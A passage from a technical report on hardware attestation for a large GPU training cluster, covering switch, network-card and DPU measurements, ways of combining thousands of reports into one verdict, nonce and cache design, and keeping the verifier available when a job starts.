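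A verifier that relies on NVIDIA's file can confirm which signing keys the tray accepts but not which kernel it loaded. An old kernel with a known security hole may produce the same PCR7 as the current one if the same key signed both. To check the kernel as well, an owner can boot a tray it trusts and record PCR4 as its own reference value. Fedorkow and colleagues list such a known-good system among the possible sources of reference values.

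None of the eight registers is meant for programs that start after the kernel. Those programs include the tray's mapping software, so a tray could pass every check described here and still supply a false map of the rack.

The next-generation switch chip answers SPDM requests itself. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* lists hashes of the chip's firmware, configuration settings and hardware configuration, all with reference values. This should make it harder to pair a genuine eRoT with a substitute switch chip, because the chip that moves the data also signs the measurements.

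### Network cards

ConnectX cards and BlueField DPUs have a root of trust inside the chip. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a six-level certificate chain. The first three certificates come with the device's firmware image, and the factory writes the fourth into write-protected memory. At every boot, the DPU generates the last two, keeps them in volatile memory and signs its measurements with the private key of the sixth. The fifth certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first updatable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, so the certificates change if the firmware does. ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards also include both hashes in their measurements, so a verifier can check them against the certificates.

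The measurements differ between products, and so do the gaps in the reference files:

| Device | Values with a reference | Values without one |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectX-8 | Firmware hashes and versions, four configuration hashes, hardware configuration, debug-token status | Card-specific hardware configuration, oldest firmware accepted, debug-token details |
| ConnectX-9 | The same, without the hardware configuration | The same, plus the hardware configuration |
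| BlueField-3 | Hashes of the security controller's, network card's and Arm processors' firmware | Rollback counters and security settings |

A ConnectX-8 or ConnectX-9 card reports whether anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset and whether one is active now. The reference value has all of these bits clear, so a card that a technician has opened for debugging fails the check until it resets, even if the token is no longer active.

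NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* lists a minimum security version for each part of the firmware, presumably the oldest version that the card will load, but the CoRIM has no value to compare it with. A card that runs current firmware but would still accept a vulnerable release from last year therefore passes. The owner can close this gap by adding its own rule that rejects any card whose minimum version is too low. The CoRIM also omits the ConnectX-9 hardware configuration, which is harder to explain because NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* includes the same entry in the reference file.

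The rollback counters and security settings in NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* are specific to each unit, so NVIDIA can't publish a single reference hash for them. An owner can record each DPU's hashes at installation and investigate any later change. This comparison only detects changes made after installation, so a DPU that arrived with bad settings would look normal.

The reference files are fairly new. NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* dates the additions for BlueField-3 to January 2025 and those for ConnectX-8 to March 2025. In an earlier edition, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, the ConnectX-7 entries cover little beyond the firmware of four boot stages. NVIDIA now offers files for ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 and BlueField-3 through an online service, according to its *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*. These files follow a draft IETF specification that NVIDIA warns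 may change, so a cluster owner who writes a verifier today may have to revise it.

### The DPU's missing operating system

A BlueField DPU has its own Arm processors, which run a full operating system, usually Linux. In many clouds this system belongs to the operator, who uses it to control a server's networking from outside the server. The BlueField-3 measurements cover the Arm firmware but not that operating system. A DPU with three correct firmware hashes could therefore run any software on top of the firmware, including a program that copies packets to another address.

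The DPU's unmeasured operating system hardly matters for secrecy if the DPU sees only ciphertext. But if the DPU encrypts traffic for the server, its operating system may be able to reach the keys or the plaintext, and the signed report gives the owner no evidence that it can't. A developer who wants the DPU to encrypt traffic should ask for separate evidence about its operating system, or at least control the image it boots.

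Collecting the evidence works much as it does on the switch tray. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes two targets, an internal and an external root of trust. The internal one reports on the DPU's network and Arm firmware, and the external one reports on the DPU's own BMC. The example cluster's total of 45,056 reports includes only one per DPU, so checking both targets would add 2,048. The BMC also logs each request, so the owner has a record of when evidence was requested and possibly by whom.

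NVIDIA's instructions require the client to supply a new nonce every time, but the first sample command, which requests all measurements, sends none. BlueField-3 has spare slots for customer-installed certificate chains, but the BMC interface supports only slot 0, so an owner who collects evidence through that interface has to rely on NVIDIA's certificates.

### Ethernet and InfiniBand switches

The switches that connect servers across a data center come from several vendors, and most public guidance for attesting them assumes a TPM instead of SPDM. RFC 9683, by Fedorkow and colleagues, describes how this should work. While the switch boots, each stage hashes the next, extends a PCR and adds an entry to a log. Later, the verifier sends a nonce and receives the log and a quote. It recomputes the PCR values from the log, checks that they match the signed values in the quote, and compares the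 relevant log entries with reference values. It should reject the switch if any check fails or if the response takes longer than its policy allows.

The RFC also deals with a compromised switch that answers with a quote from a healthy one. It requires each switch to have two keys in its TPM, an identity key and an attestation key, with certificates that contain the same serial number and come from the same manufacturer. The verifier uses the identity key to confirm which switch it is connected to, and the attestation key to check the quote. If the serial numbers differ, the quote came from a different device.

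This is stricter than the Redfish examples for the BlueField DPU, which log in with the root password and turn off checking of the BMC's certificate. The client therefore can't tell which machine it has reached and may be giving the password to an impostor. The signed measurements are still valid, but the owner's device list has to link the connection to the device.

Vendor support for TPM attestation has grown in the last two years, although it is uneven:

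- NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches measure their startup firmware, boot loaders, kernel and secure-boot certificates, according to NVIDIA's *TPM*. The attestation chapter of the June 2026 manual from NVIDIA covers only the TPM, with no SPDM procedure like the one for the GB200 tray.
- NVOS added commands in March 2025 for an attestation certificate that the switch's owner issues, as NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* records. This could let a developer identify its own switches without keeping a separate list of NVIDIA serial numbers.
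- For Arista, a maker of Ethernet switches, Sun (2025) describes measured boot with TPM quotes. Mahabaleshwar (2026) then documents two services: enrollz, which verifies a switch's TPM identity and replaces its owner certificates, and attestz, which checks the PCRs.
- Attestz comes from OpenConfig, a group that writes vendor-neutral interfaces for network equipment. Bazel Central Registry's *openconfig_attestz* (2026) shows version 0.5.0 in October 2025 and 0.6.18 a year later. The numbering suggests that the interface is still settling.
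- SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, runs on Linux, so an operator can combine a switch's TPM with Keylime, a general attestation tool. It can also hash the switch's configuration into a spare PCR, which would reveal a changed routing rule that firmware measurements miss. The operator has to build and maintain this combination itself.

The number of reports isn't much of an obstacle. In a three-layer network of 64-port switches, the example cluster would need 1,280 switches to run all 16,384 of its network cards at full speed. One quote from each switch would add about 3% to the number of reports the cluster already produces.

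### Do the switches need attesting at all?

One argument against attesting switches is that their evidence passes through the BMC. The BMC can't forge a report that the eRoT signs, but it can withhold one or relay the request to a healthy tray. In a rented cluster, the operator owns the BMC and is unlikely to give a customer the root password. The customer would more likely send nonces to the operator and receive signed reports in return. That can work if the customer picks the nonces and keeps its own list of which serial numbers belong in which rack.

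Evidence from switches also mostly describes how they started. If an attacker breaks into the operating system of a running switch, the startup firmware and boot registers don't change, and the next quote looks the same as the last. Fedorkow and colleagues put continuous attestation of running software outside the scope of their guide. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) make the broader criticism that attestation usually covers only a few components, which lets a clever adversary mislead whoever relies on it. The DPU, with its unmeasured operating system, is a good example of this problem. They propose layered attestations instead.

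The most serious objection is that the switches that pass attestation may not be the ones carrying the traffic. The RFC doesn't cover a device's connections, so an operator could present valid quotes from all 1,280 switches while routing the job through another switch or tapping a cable, and verification would still succeed. A thief could also move a TPM from a genuine switch into a counterfeit, which can make the counterfeit hard to distinguish from the original.

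Fedorkow and colleagues come closest to a remedy with a peer-to-peer mode, in which two neighboring switches attest to each other. They suggest carrying the evidence in the standard protocols that authenticate or encrypt a link, which would keep a switch that hadn't attested from joining the path unnoticed. But every switch would need reference values and a policy for each neighbor, and the RFC leaves the details to others.

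End-to-end encryption avoids most of these problems because it doesn't matter which switch carried the packet or what was running on it. Encrypting traffic between servers therefore does more for secrecy than attesting the 1,280 switches between them. Attestation is still worth its 3% for finding outdated or altered switches before they cause trouble, but a failed quote from a switch that sees only ciphertext is a reason to repair the switch, and probably not to withhold the cluster's keys.

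In-network reduction is the exception because a switch has to read gradients to add them up, which rules out end-to-end encryption. The developer then has to rely on an attestation quote, which describes the last boot and doesn't show which switch did the adding. Unless the vendor can offer better evidence, a developer concerned about a hostile operator should leave the feature off and accept the slower all-reduce.

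## Combining thousands of reports into one verdict

The cluster's owner has to turn the reports from the CPUs, GPUs, switches and network cards into a decision that the key broker can act on. The broker needs a signed list of the servers that passed, because a single yes or no for the whole cluster isn't very useful. If one network card out of the 45,056 devices fails attestation, the broker should refuse keys to that card's server and give them to the other 2,047.

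One central verifier can read every report and produce that list. A verifier in each server or rack can also check the local reports and pass a signed result upward, or the devices can check one another and send up a combined answer.

### One verifier that reads everything

NVIDIA's cloud service is already a central verifier for GPUs. It signs its results as Entity Attestation Tokens (EATs), a format the IETF standardized in RFC 9711. An EAT is a signed list of *claims* about a device, such as its identifier, its firmware version and the nonce it responded to. One token can contain sections for several parts of a larger system.

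NVIDIA says the service handles data centers with thousands of GPUs without slowing down, but gives no figures with the claim. The claim is plausible because checking signatures takes little computation. If every report took six signature checks, as an H100's does (five certificates and the report itself), a full pass over the example cluster would take about 270,000 checks. At an assumed one millisecond each, a 64-core server would finish in about four seconds. Collecting the evidence and surviving an outage are harder than checking the signatures.

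A central verifier receives all the evidence, so it can identify each failed device and check each nonce itself. However, its operator also gets an inventory of the cluster. NVIDIA collects each client's IP address and each GPU's unique identity, which may bother a developer who wants to keep the size of its cluster secret.

Intel's composite token covers at most eight GPUs, so the example cluster would need 2,048 requests, and its owner would still have to combine the resulting tokens. Intel recommends that policies mainly check the token's overall pass-or-fail field, but a broker that reads only this field can't identify which GPU failed.

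The sample token also includes a SHA-256 digest for each GPU. EAT uses such digests to refer to claims that are sent separately, which can keep a group token short. Digests for all 16,384 GPUs would take up about half a megabyte.

### A hierarchy of verifiers

By default, Intel's service relies on NVIDIA to judge the GPUs. It checks the certificate on the token that NVIDIA returns and copies the claims into its own token. In the sample, these claims appear without NVIDIA's signature, so the key broker must trust that Intel copied them correctly.

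This is a small hierarchy of verifiers. Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers*, an IETF working-group draft, set out the general pattern. They argue that one verifier is unlikely to hold the reference values for every vendor's devices, and that some vendors don't want to reveal theirs. Their hierarchy works as follows:

1. A *lead verifier* receives the combined evidence, checks its signature if it has one, and splits the evidence into parts.
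2. It sends each part to a *component verifier*, for example one that the GPU's manufacturer runs.
3. Each component verifier appraises its part and returns a signed partial result.
4. The lead verifier checks these signatures, applies its own policy and combines the partial results into one aggregated result.

The draft also describes a cascade, in which each verifier checks what it can and forwards to the next verifier the evidence and the results so far. A cascade is less suitable for a large cluster because any verifier in the chain can block or alter the process.

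Deshpande and colleagues divide the work by component. A cluster's owner could also divide it by location, with a verifier in each server that reads the server's 22 reports and signs one result. The central verifier would then read 2,048 results instead of 45,056 reports. But, as with the PPCIE Verifier, the local verifier's result provides little assurance without a CPU report that covers the verifier's program, and the central verifier would also have to check that report for every server.

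An intermediate verifier can also return a false result. If it leaves out a device, the central verifier can detect the gap by comparing the result with the cluster's device list. If it reuses an old result, the nonce will be wrong, provided that every verifier passes the nonce along, as Deshpande and colleagues require. But if it reports that a failed device passed, the central verifier can't detect this from the signed result. Deshpande and colleagues describe a compromised lead verifier as a single point of failure, and recommend that owners harden it and make its operations auditable.

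Spot checks don't help much here, because a thief needs only one server. If the central verifier asks for the original evidence from 100 randomly chosen servers, it has about a 5% chance of catching an intermediate verifier that lied about one server. The central verifier would have to re-check everything to be sure, which removes most of the benefit of a hierarchy.

The key broker could instead collect results from several verifiers and combine them itself. *Handling multiple verifiers in RATS architecture* (Zhang, Labiod et al., 2024) proposed this because verifiers may behave inconsistently. A broker might require a pass from both NVIDIA's service and a verifier that the developer runs, but the two would be less independent than they look. Intel's service can use a local GPU verifier, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

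The standards for combining attestation reports are unfinished. The multiple-verifier draft expires on November 6, 2026, unless it is updated, and message formats are outside its scope. IETF's *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (2026) was meant to define the ways components can form a larger attester, but its contents have moved to a working-group wiki, and the draft now only points there.

### Devices that check one another

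Research on a different kind of machine has reduced the verifier's work much further. In *collective attestation*, also called swarm attestation, the devices themselves share the work of combining reports. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first protocol of this kind.

Before a SEDA network goes into use, its operator gives each device a signing key and a certificate for its approved software. Neighboring devices exchange certificates, and each pair agrees on a shared secret key. A round then runs like this:

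1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, the *initiator*.
2. The initiator creates a session number and sends it to its neighbors, with a fresh nonce for each. They pass the session number on in the same way. Each device treats the first sender as its parent and turns away later requests with the same number, so the requests form a tree and no device counts twice.
3. Each device measures its software and computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the shared key can produce, over the measurement and its parent's nonce. The parent computes the tag that approved software would give and compares the two.
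4. Each device also sends its parent two counts under a second MAC: p, the number of devices below it that passed, and t, the total number below it. The parent adds up the counts from its children:

 p = Σ (bⱼ + pⱼ), t = Σ (1 + tⱼ)

 where bⱼ is 1 if child j passed and 0 if it failed.
5. The initiator signs the final counts, its own measurement and the verifier's nonce. The verifier accepts if the signature is valid and p = t = s − 1, where s is the number of devices in the network.

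A device that doesn't answer adds nothing to either count, so the total falls short of s − 1 and the round fails.

Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of 10 to 1,000,000 devices, using timings from two prototype designs that ran at 8 and 24 MHz. The running time grew logarithmically with the number of devices in trees and linearly in chains and stars.

SEDA reports how many devices failed but not which ones, although the paper sketches an extension that adds their identifiers. SEDA's more serious weakness is that every device must trust its children's counts. An attacker who physically extracts one device's keys can forge the results for that device and everything below it. If the example cluster's servers formed a tree with four children each, a server just below the initiator would report results for about 500 others.

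A year later, *SANA* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues) removed the need to trust the devices in the middle, called aggregators. The network's owner first gives the verifier a signed list of good software measurements. The verifier sends this list and a random challenge through the network. Each device with good software signs the same message M, which contains a hash of the list and the challenge, while a device with bad software signs its own measurement. The aggregators multiply the signatures together.

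If device i has the secret key xᵢ, its signature on M is H(M)^xᵢ and its public key is g^xᵢ. When all devices are healthy, the combined signature S and the combined public key K are

S = H(M)^(x₁ + … + xₙ), K = g^(x₁ + … + xₙ)

and the verifier needs to check only one equation, e(S, g) = e(H(M), K), however many devices signed. Here e is a *pairing*, a function that makes it possible to compare the hidden exponents without knowing them. An aggregator can drop a signature, which makes the check fail, but it can't create one for another device. Devices with bad software add their own terms to the equation, and the verifier gets their identities and measurements.

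Ambrosin and colleagues attested 1,000,000 devices in 2.5 seconds in simulation. SEDA was faster when all the devices were low-end, but the gap narrowed to as little as 1.5 seconds when the intermediate devices were all more powerful, half of them Raspberry Pis.

### Does collective attestation suit servers?

SEDA avoids signatures because it estimates that one would take an 8 MHz device about 57 seconds, while a MAC would take 48 milliseconds. Servers in a training cluster can sign quickly, and a central verifier could check all the reports in seconds, so the cluster's owner doesn't need the savings that SEDA and SANA offer.

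They would also be hard to deploy. NVIDIA's GPUs and Intel's CPUs sign their reports with ordinary elliptic-curve signatures, which don't combine as SANA's do, so software in each server would need to add a SANA signature. A single device that doesn't answer also makes SANA's combined check fail until the verifier identifies which key to leave out. If most failures were timeouts, the rate assumed earlier, one report in 10,000, would cause this in nearly every pass.

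SEDA also suggests testing only a random sample. By its calculation, in networks of more than 100,000 devices, a sample of about 9% estimates the share of healthy devices to within 1%, with 95% confidence. This may be enough for a network of sensors, but a 9% sample would miss a single bad server 91% of the time.

Later work has kept to small devices. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols and describes the typical target as a low-cost device with little memory. Most of these protocols can now return a list of devices instead of a bare yes or no. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) still targets the Internet of Things. No collective protocol for data-center servers seems to have appeared.

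Some of the ideas might carry over. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a protocol that doesn't trust its intermediate verifiers and attests them periodically, which would make sense for rack verifiers too. Hsu and colleagues assume that the cloud service relaying the attestation may have a malicious administrator. A developer renting a data center is in a similar position. In their design, a device's TPM releases the secret behind the session key only if the device's boot measurements match the approved ones, so a device with the wrong software can't get the key.

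| Design | What the central verifier checks in the example cluster | Can it name the failed devices? | What an intermediary could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central verifier | 45,056 reports | Yes | No intermediary, though a host can withhold reports |
| One verifier per server | 2,048 results and CPU reports | Yes, if the results list them | A failed device that it reports as passed |
| SEDA | One signature and two counts | Only with the extension | Any failure below it, if an attacker has its keys |
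| SANA | One combined signature | Yes, with their measurements | Nothing, but it can make the check fail |

### Committing to the evidence with a Merkle tree

An intermediate verifier is less likely to lie if an auditor can later prove it. The owner can arrange this with a *Merkle tree*, a way of summarizing many records in one hash. The verifier hashes each of the 45,056 reports, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

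parent = H(left ‖ right)

The verifier hashes each report, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one hash, the *root*, is left. It signs the root together with the verdict. If anyone changes a report afterward, that report no longer matches the root.

To prove that a particular report was included, the verifier supplies the report and the neighboring hash at each level. The auditor recomputes the path and compares the result with the signed root. A tree with 15 levels of hashing holds only 32,768 reports and one with 16 holds 65,536, so a proof for the example cluster needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes with SHA-256. The tree can follow the cluster's hierarchy, with 5 levels for each server's 22 reports and another 11 for the 2,048 servers.

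Each leaf should contain the device's report and the verdict on the device, and each device should have a fixed position in the tree, in the order of the cluster's device list. Otherwise a verifier could leave out a failed device, and nobody could tell from the root.

A verifier that approves a bad report must either include it in the Merkle tree, where an auditor can find it, or leave a gap. The tree's root doesn't prove that the reports passed or that anyone checked them, so the audit works only if somebody keeps the reports. The owner can easily keep them all, since one full pass would take about 450 MB at an assumed 10 KB per report. But an audit often happens after the broker has released the keys, so the tree is better for catching a dishonest verifier than for stopping one.

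### One nonce per device or one per round

The verifier can send each device its own nonce or send every device in a round the same one. With a shared nonce, an auditor needs only one number to confirm that 45,056 reports belong to the same round. SANA depends on a shared challenge because its signatures combine neatly only when the devices sign the same message. In Intel's sample token, both GPUs also used the same nonce.

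A shared nonce makes it easier for a host to submit a healthy device's report a second time in place of a bad device's. Separate nonces don't prevent the substitution, because the host can relay the bad device's nonce to the healthy device. In both cases, the verifier has to compare the reported serial numbers with the device list.

The more important difference is timing. If a round takes ten minutes, a device can answer a shared nonce in the first second and then restart with other firmware, and its report will still look current when the round ends. With separate nonces, the verifier can send each one only when it is ready to read the answer, and give each device a few seconds to respond.

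An owner can get most of both benefits by deriving the nonces from one secret random number, N:

nonceᵢ = H(N ‖ serial numberᵢ)

The verifier sends each device its nonce at the right moment and publishes N after the round, so an auditor can recompute all 45,056 values.

In a hierarchy, the lead verifier has to check that the evidence is recent. Deshpande and colleagues allow a nonce, synchronized clocks, or a marker sent to all devices at intervals. SEDA gives the verifier much less proof that the evidence is recent, because the verifier's nonce reaches only the initiator. Every other device answers a nonce that its parent chose, so the verifier relies on the parents to check that the answers are new.

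Whichever method the owner chooses, the reports behind a cluster-wide verdict will have different ages, so the verdict's expiry should depend on the age of its oldest report rather than on when the verifier signed it.

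## Keeping the verifier fast and available when a job starts

A synchronous run can't start until the verifier has checked every server, so the whole cluster waits if the verifier is slow or down. The verifier has to check about 750 reports a second to finish the example cluster's 45,056 in 60 seconds. It also needs reference values and certificate information from NVIDIA, which it must either fetch over the internet or keep copies of.

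### What one GPU check fetches

NVIDIA runs three services for attestation. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is its hosted verifier. The RIM (reference integrity manifest) service publishes the reference values for each driver and firmware version. The OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) service reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown.

With the hosted verifier, a server sends its GPU's evidence to NRAS and waits. NRAS calls the other two services before it gives a verdict, according to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA.

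A local verifier replaces only NRAS. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it collects and checks the evidence itself but still uses the RIM and OCSP services. The GPU check needs a reference file for the driver and another for the VBIOS. Intel's sample token shows a revocation status for each of three certificate chains, the GPU's own and one per file. Without stored copies, a local check therefore takes at least five lookups, two for the files and three for revocation status.

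NVIDIA's *Integration Options* nevertheless says local verification has "zero network dependencies after setup". That can only be true if the owner stores everything beforehand. NVIDIA's current software can read reference files from disk, which replaces two of the five lookups, but the verifier still needs another source for the certificate status.

Network cards need one more download. In April 2025, a contributor to the IETF wiki fetched the reference file for a ConnectX-7 card. The response was only 1,164 bytes, but the certificate for checking its signature was at a separate address.

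### Where the minute goes

Each server collects its own evidence, so collection time doesn't grow with the cluster. Published timings are scarce, but if each report took a second and a server collected its 22 reports one after another, collection would take 22 of the 60 seconds. Querying the devices in parallel would take much less time. Sending the reports to the verifier takes about 7.5 MB a second of bandwidth, at the 10 KB per report assumed earlier. Signature checking isn't a bottleneck, as calculated earlier.

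The lookups are a bigger problem. If every device needed five, as a GPU does, the verifier would have to make about 225,000 lookups, or 3,750 a second to finish within the minute. At an assumed 50 milliseconds each, they would take more than three hours one at a time, so the verifier would need about 190 in progress at once. A program can easily do that, but NVIDIA may not be willing to answer one customer that quickly.

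Most of these lookups are repeats. GPUs with the same driver and VBIOS use the same two reference files, so a cluster with uniform firmware might need half a dozen files in total, plus the status of the certificates that signed them. Each device has its own certificate, though, which leaves one status query per device, or about 750 a second. A hierarchy of verifiers doesn't reduce this number, because the verifiers still have to check every device's certificate.

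NRAS can take several devices in one request. With one request for a server's eight GPUs and another for its four NVSwitches, the example cluster would send 4,096 requests, or 68 a second. But the interfaces listed in NVIDIA's *Releases*, the NRAS change log, cover only GPUs and NVSwitches, and NVIDIA's *Introduction* treats support for other kinds of device as future work. The owner would need to run a separate verifier for the 18,432 reports from network cards and DPUs, about 41% of the total. The confidential VMs' reports go to a CPU verifier such as Intel's.

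The most likely bottleneck is therefore the traffic to NVIDIA, and in particular any limit that NVIDIA sets on it.

### API keys and rate limits

NVIDIA announced that all three services would require API keys from August 15, 2025. After that date it would rate-limit requests without a key, which would "significantly reduce service performance". The notice doesn't give the limit.

NVIDIA seems to have relaxed its requirement that requests to NRAS include a key. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* still described the keys as "currently an optional step" that would become mandatory. In June 2026, Intel warned its customers that NRAS doesn't guarantee availability to requests without a key and may throttle them. Such requests probably still work, up to an unpublished rate limit.

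A company training a commercial model should get a key anyway. NVIDIA's license terms require a paid license for commercial use (NVIDIA, 2026) and rule out production use of the free research tier (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA hasn't published a rate limit for paying customers either, so the owner should ask for one in writing and rehearse a full start before the real one.

Expired keys can also cause outages. NVIDIA's *Authentication Key Generation* explains that one service key works for NRAS, RIM and OCSP, and that the owner chooses when it expires. If nobody renews it before then, all three services may slow down or refuse requests at the same time.

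An update to the service can have a similar effect. On August 5, 2025, ten days before the announced deadline, NVIDIA changed how clients present their keys to NRAS, and older client software stopped being compatible. If the confidential VM's measured image includes that software, updating it changes the image's measurement, and the owner must approve the new measurement before any server can pass attestation again.

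### Hosted, local and self-managed verifiers

NVIDIA, which is grading its own products, rates its hosted service "highest" for security and the alternatives "high". Its reason seems to be that the hosted service keeps reference values and verdicts off the customer's machines, which an attacker may control. This is a good argument against running the verifier on the server it checks, but a weaker one against a separate verifier that the cluster's owner runs on a few well-protected machines.

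The main self-managed product is Trust Outpost. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a complete on-premises solution for large or isolated sites, available by agreement with NVIDIA. The license terms describe it only as software for caching RIM and OCSP data. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's comparison listed its network dependency as "None". The current edition lists it as "Low", which is more plausible because the cache has to be refilled. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* includes the source code among the downloads, so customers can inspect what they run.

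Running a key broker in-house doesn't by itself remove the dependence on NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's instructions for confidential containers, the owner hosts Trustee, but Trustee is set up to send GPU evidence to NRAS.

Using Intel's service makes verification depend on another company. If NRAS times out or is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and no token, even for a healthy CPU. If each service were available 99% of the time and failed independently, both would be available about 98% of the time. Intel's optional local GPU verifier avoids only the call to NRAS.

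| Option | Outside requests at job start | If NVIDIA's services are down | Whom the owner trusts, besides NVIDIA as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | Two per server | No verdicts | NVIDIA as the judge |
| Local verifier | Up to five lookups per GPU, fewer with stored files | Fails without stored data | The verifier's software on each server |
| Trust Outpost | Few or none while its cache is current | Works until the cached data is too old | Whoever keeps the cache up to date |
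| Intel, default setup | One per server | No token | Intel and NVIDIA as judges |

NVIDIA and Intel don't publish response times for these options, so the request counts are the best available guide to speed.

For a cluster of this size, the owner's own verifier with a local cache looks like the best choice. It avoids the rate limit when the job starts, and it can use one policy for GPUs, switches and network cards. But the owner takes on more work, including keeping the cache current.

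### Caching, and how a cache can hide a revocation

NVIDIA signs its reference files and OCSP responses, so a cache can't forge a good status for a revoked GPU if the verifier checks the signatures. The cache can still return an old response that was correct when NVIDIA signed it.

The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate a minute after signing that answer, a verifier that reused it could keep accepting the GPU for almost a day, or indefinitely if it ignored the expiry time.

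The certificates' expiry dates are too far off to help much. In Intel's sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. The certificate behind the ConnectX-7 reference file lasts until the end of 2039. If someone steals a GPU's attestation key or the key that signs those reference files, revocation is the only way to withdraw it. Reference files can also go out of date. The IETF contributor found that the RIM service sends no instructions on how long to keep a file, so the choice is left to each client.

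An OCSP request can include a nonce to protect against replayed answers. A cache can't answer a request that has a fresh nonce, so the owner has to choose between caching and this protection. NVIDIA's sample command leaves the nonce out. An owner who uses a cache should include a nonce in the requests that refill it and have the verifier reject any answer older than a fixed limit.

The status of a certificate doesn't depend on the job, so the cache can collect the answers long before the job starts. If NVIDIA generates a new answer for each request, the refresh rate determines how long a revocation can stay hidden:

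| How often the cache refreshes | Queries a second for 45,056 devices | Longest a revocation stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 0.5 | A day |
| Every hour | 13 | An hour |
| Every five minutes | 150 | Five minutes |

Refreshing revocation data hourly seems a sensible compromise. A short delay usually adds little risk, because an attacker who has extracted a GPU's key has probably been using it for days or weeks before NVIDIA finds out. The first day matters more when the revocation follows a published vulnerability, because many attackers learn of the vulnerability at the same time. An owner who learns of the problem directly can remove the affected devices from the cluster's device list immediately, without waiting for NVIDIA.

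The hosted service has caches too. In February 2025 NVIDIA released a fix for "regular cache invalidation" in NRAS, but didn't say what the cache held or whether anyone had received an outdated result. NVIDIA marks the reference certificates for pre-release drivers as "on hold", a form of revocation. NRAS used to accept them anyway, but since December 2024 it has done so only if the client asks. A server with an unchanged pre-release driver could therefore have passed one week and failed the next.

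A customer renting a cluster may depend on the operator's cache. NVIDIA's license terms require an operator that caches this data for its customers to publish how often it does so and to tell them promptly about revocations. The customer can then compare the operator's refresh interval with its own limit. But a hostile operator might not honor the terms, so the customer's verifier should still check the age of each answer.

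### When the verifier is down

NVIDIA (2025) sets a monthly target of 99% availability for its attestation services, which allows about seven hours of downtime in 30 days. The calculation leaves out maintenance, cyberattacks and any outage under 15 minutes. It also counts the service as available whenever its health-check address returns something other than a server error, so slow verdicts wouldn't count against the target. If NVIDIA misses the target, the customer gets a credit that extends the subscription.

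There is little public evidence of outages. NVIDIA's status page records a problem with NGC, the cloud platform that also hosts its attestation services, from 08:40 to 11:20 Pacific time on June 10, 2025. The entry doesn't mention NRAS, RIM or OCSP, so the problem may not have affected them. An attestation outage of that length at the start of a 16,384-GPU job would leave the GPUs idle for about 44,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $87,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

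The owner can avoid the cost by *failing open*, which means releasing keys when the verifier can't respond. But a hostile cloud operator controls the network between the cluster and NVIDIA and can cause an outage by dropping packets, so against that attacker failing open is the same as having no attestation. *Failing closed*, which means refusing keys until the verifier recovers, lets the operator delay the job, but the operator can already do that by unplugging a server. The owner should fail closed when the run's weights are worth far more than a few hours of GPU time.

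A cache makes this choice easier, because only the revocation status gets older during an outage. Once the reference files are on site, the verifier can check the nonce, the device's signature and the measurements without outside help, and a failure in any of these should always block the keys. If the cache refreshes the revocation status every hour and the verifier accepts a status up to 24 hours old, the cluster could start normally for about 23 hours after the OCSP service failed. An attacker who blocks the refresh gets the same grace period, so the limit should be the longest delay the owner could accept in a real attack.

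If all 2,048 servers retry every five seconds, the service will receive about 410 requests a second as it recovers, and a rate limit could reject many of them again. Random delays between retries would spread out the load. Intel recommends that client software retry, but warns that a long delay can outlast the nonce, and the server then has to collect new evidence. Intel's sample token is valid for five minutes, so a server that passes early in a slow start may have to repeat the check.

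### Replicating and attesting the verifier

An owner who runs the verifier also has to keep it available. Running three or more copies in separate rooms or buildings would cost little. Each copy should hold a full cache, because copies that all depend on the same NVIDIA service will fail together if that service goes down.

The copies must share some information. A server may get its nonce from one copy and send its reports to another. If the copies derive nonces from one secret number, as described earlier, each can recompute the nonce without consulting the others. They also need the same policy and reference values. If one copy still accepts vulnerable firmware that the others reject, an attacker can keep retrying until a request reaches that copy. The key broker should reject verdicts from any copy whose policy version is out of date.

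The verifier's signing key is as valuable as the keys it protects, since anyone who has it can approve any machine. NVIDIA says that its hosted verifier, NRAS, runs in a "secure, attested enclave", meaning that the verifier is itself attested. NVIDIA's introduction to NRAS doesn't explain how a customer could check that evidence. The token's signature shows that the verdict came from NVIDIA, but not which software produced it. Intel's sample token lists identifiers for the verifier instances, but Intel advises customers not to use them in policy.

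The owner of a self-managed verifier can run each copy in a confidential VM, compute its expected measurement in advance and check its CPU report before trusting its signing key. Something outside the verifier has to do this check, because a compromised verifier could approve itself. With only three copies, an administrator could do it from a separate, well-protected computer, ideally with a second person to approve the result. The check doesn't need a GPU, so it doesn't depend on NVIDIA.

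The copies should also run outside the training cluster and be able to start without depending on it. If the verifier's disk is encrypted and the key broker releases the disk key only after a verdict from the verifier, neither could start after a power cut. The owner needs a way to unlock the first copy by hand and should test that method before the run begins.

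## Admitting nodes to the cluster and releasing keys

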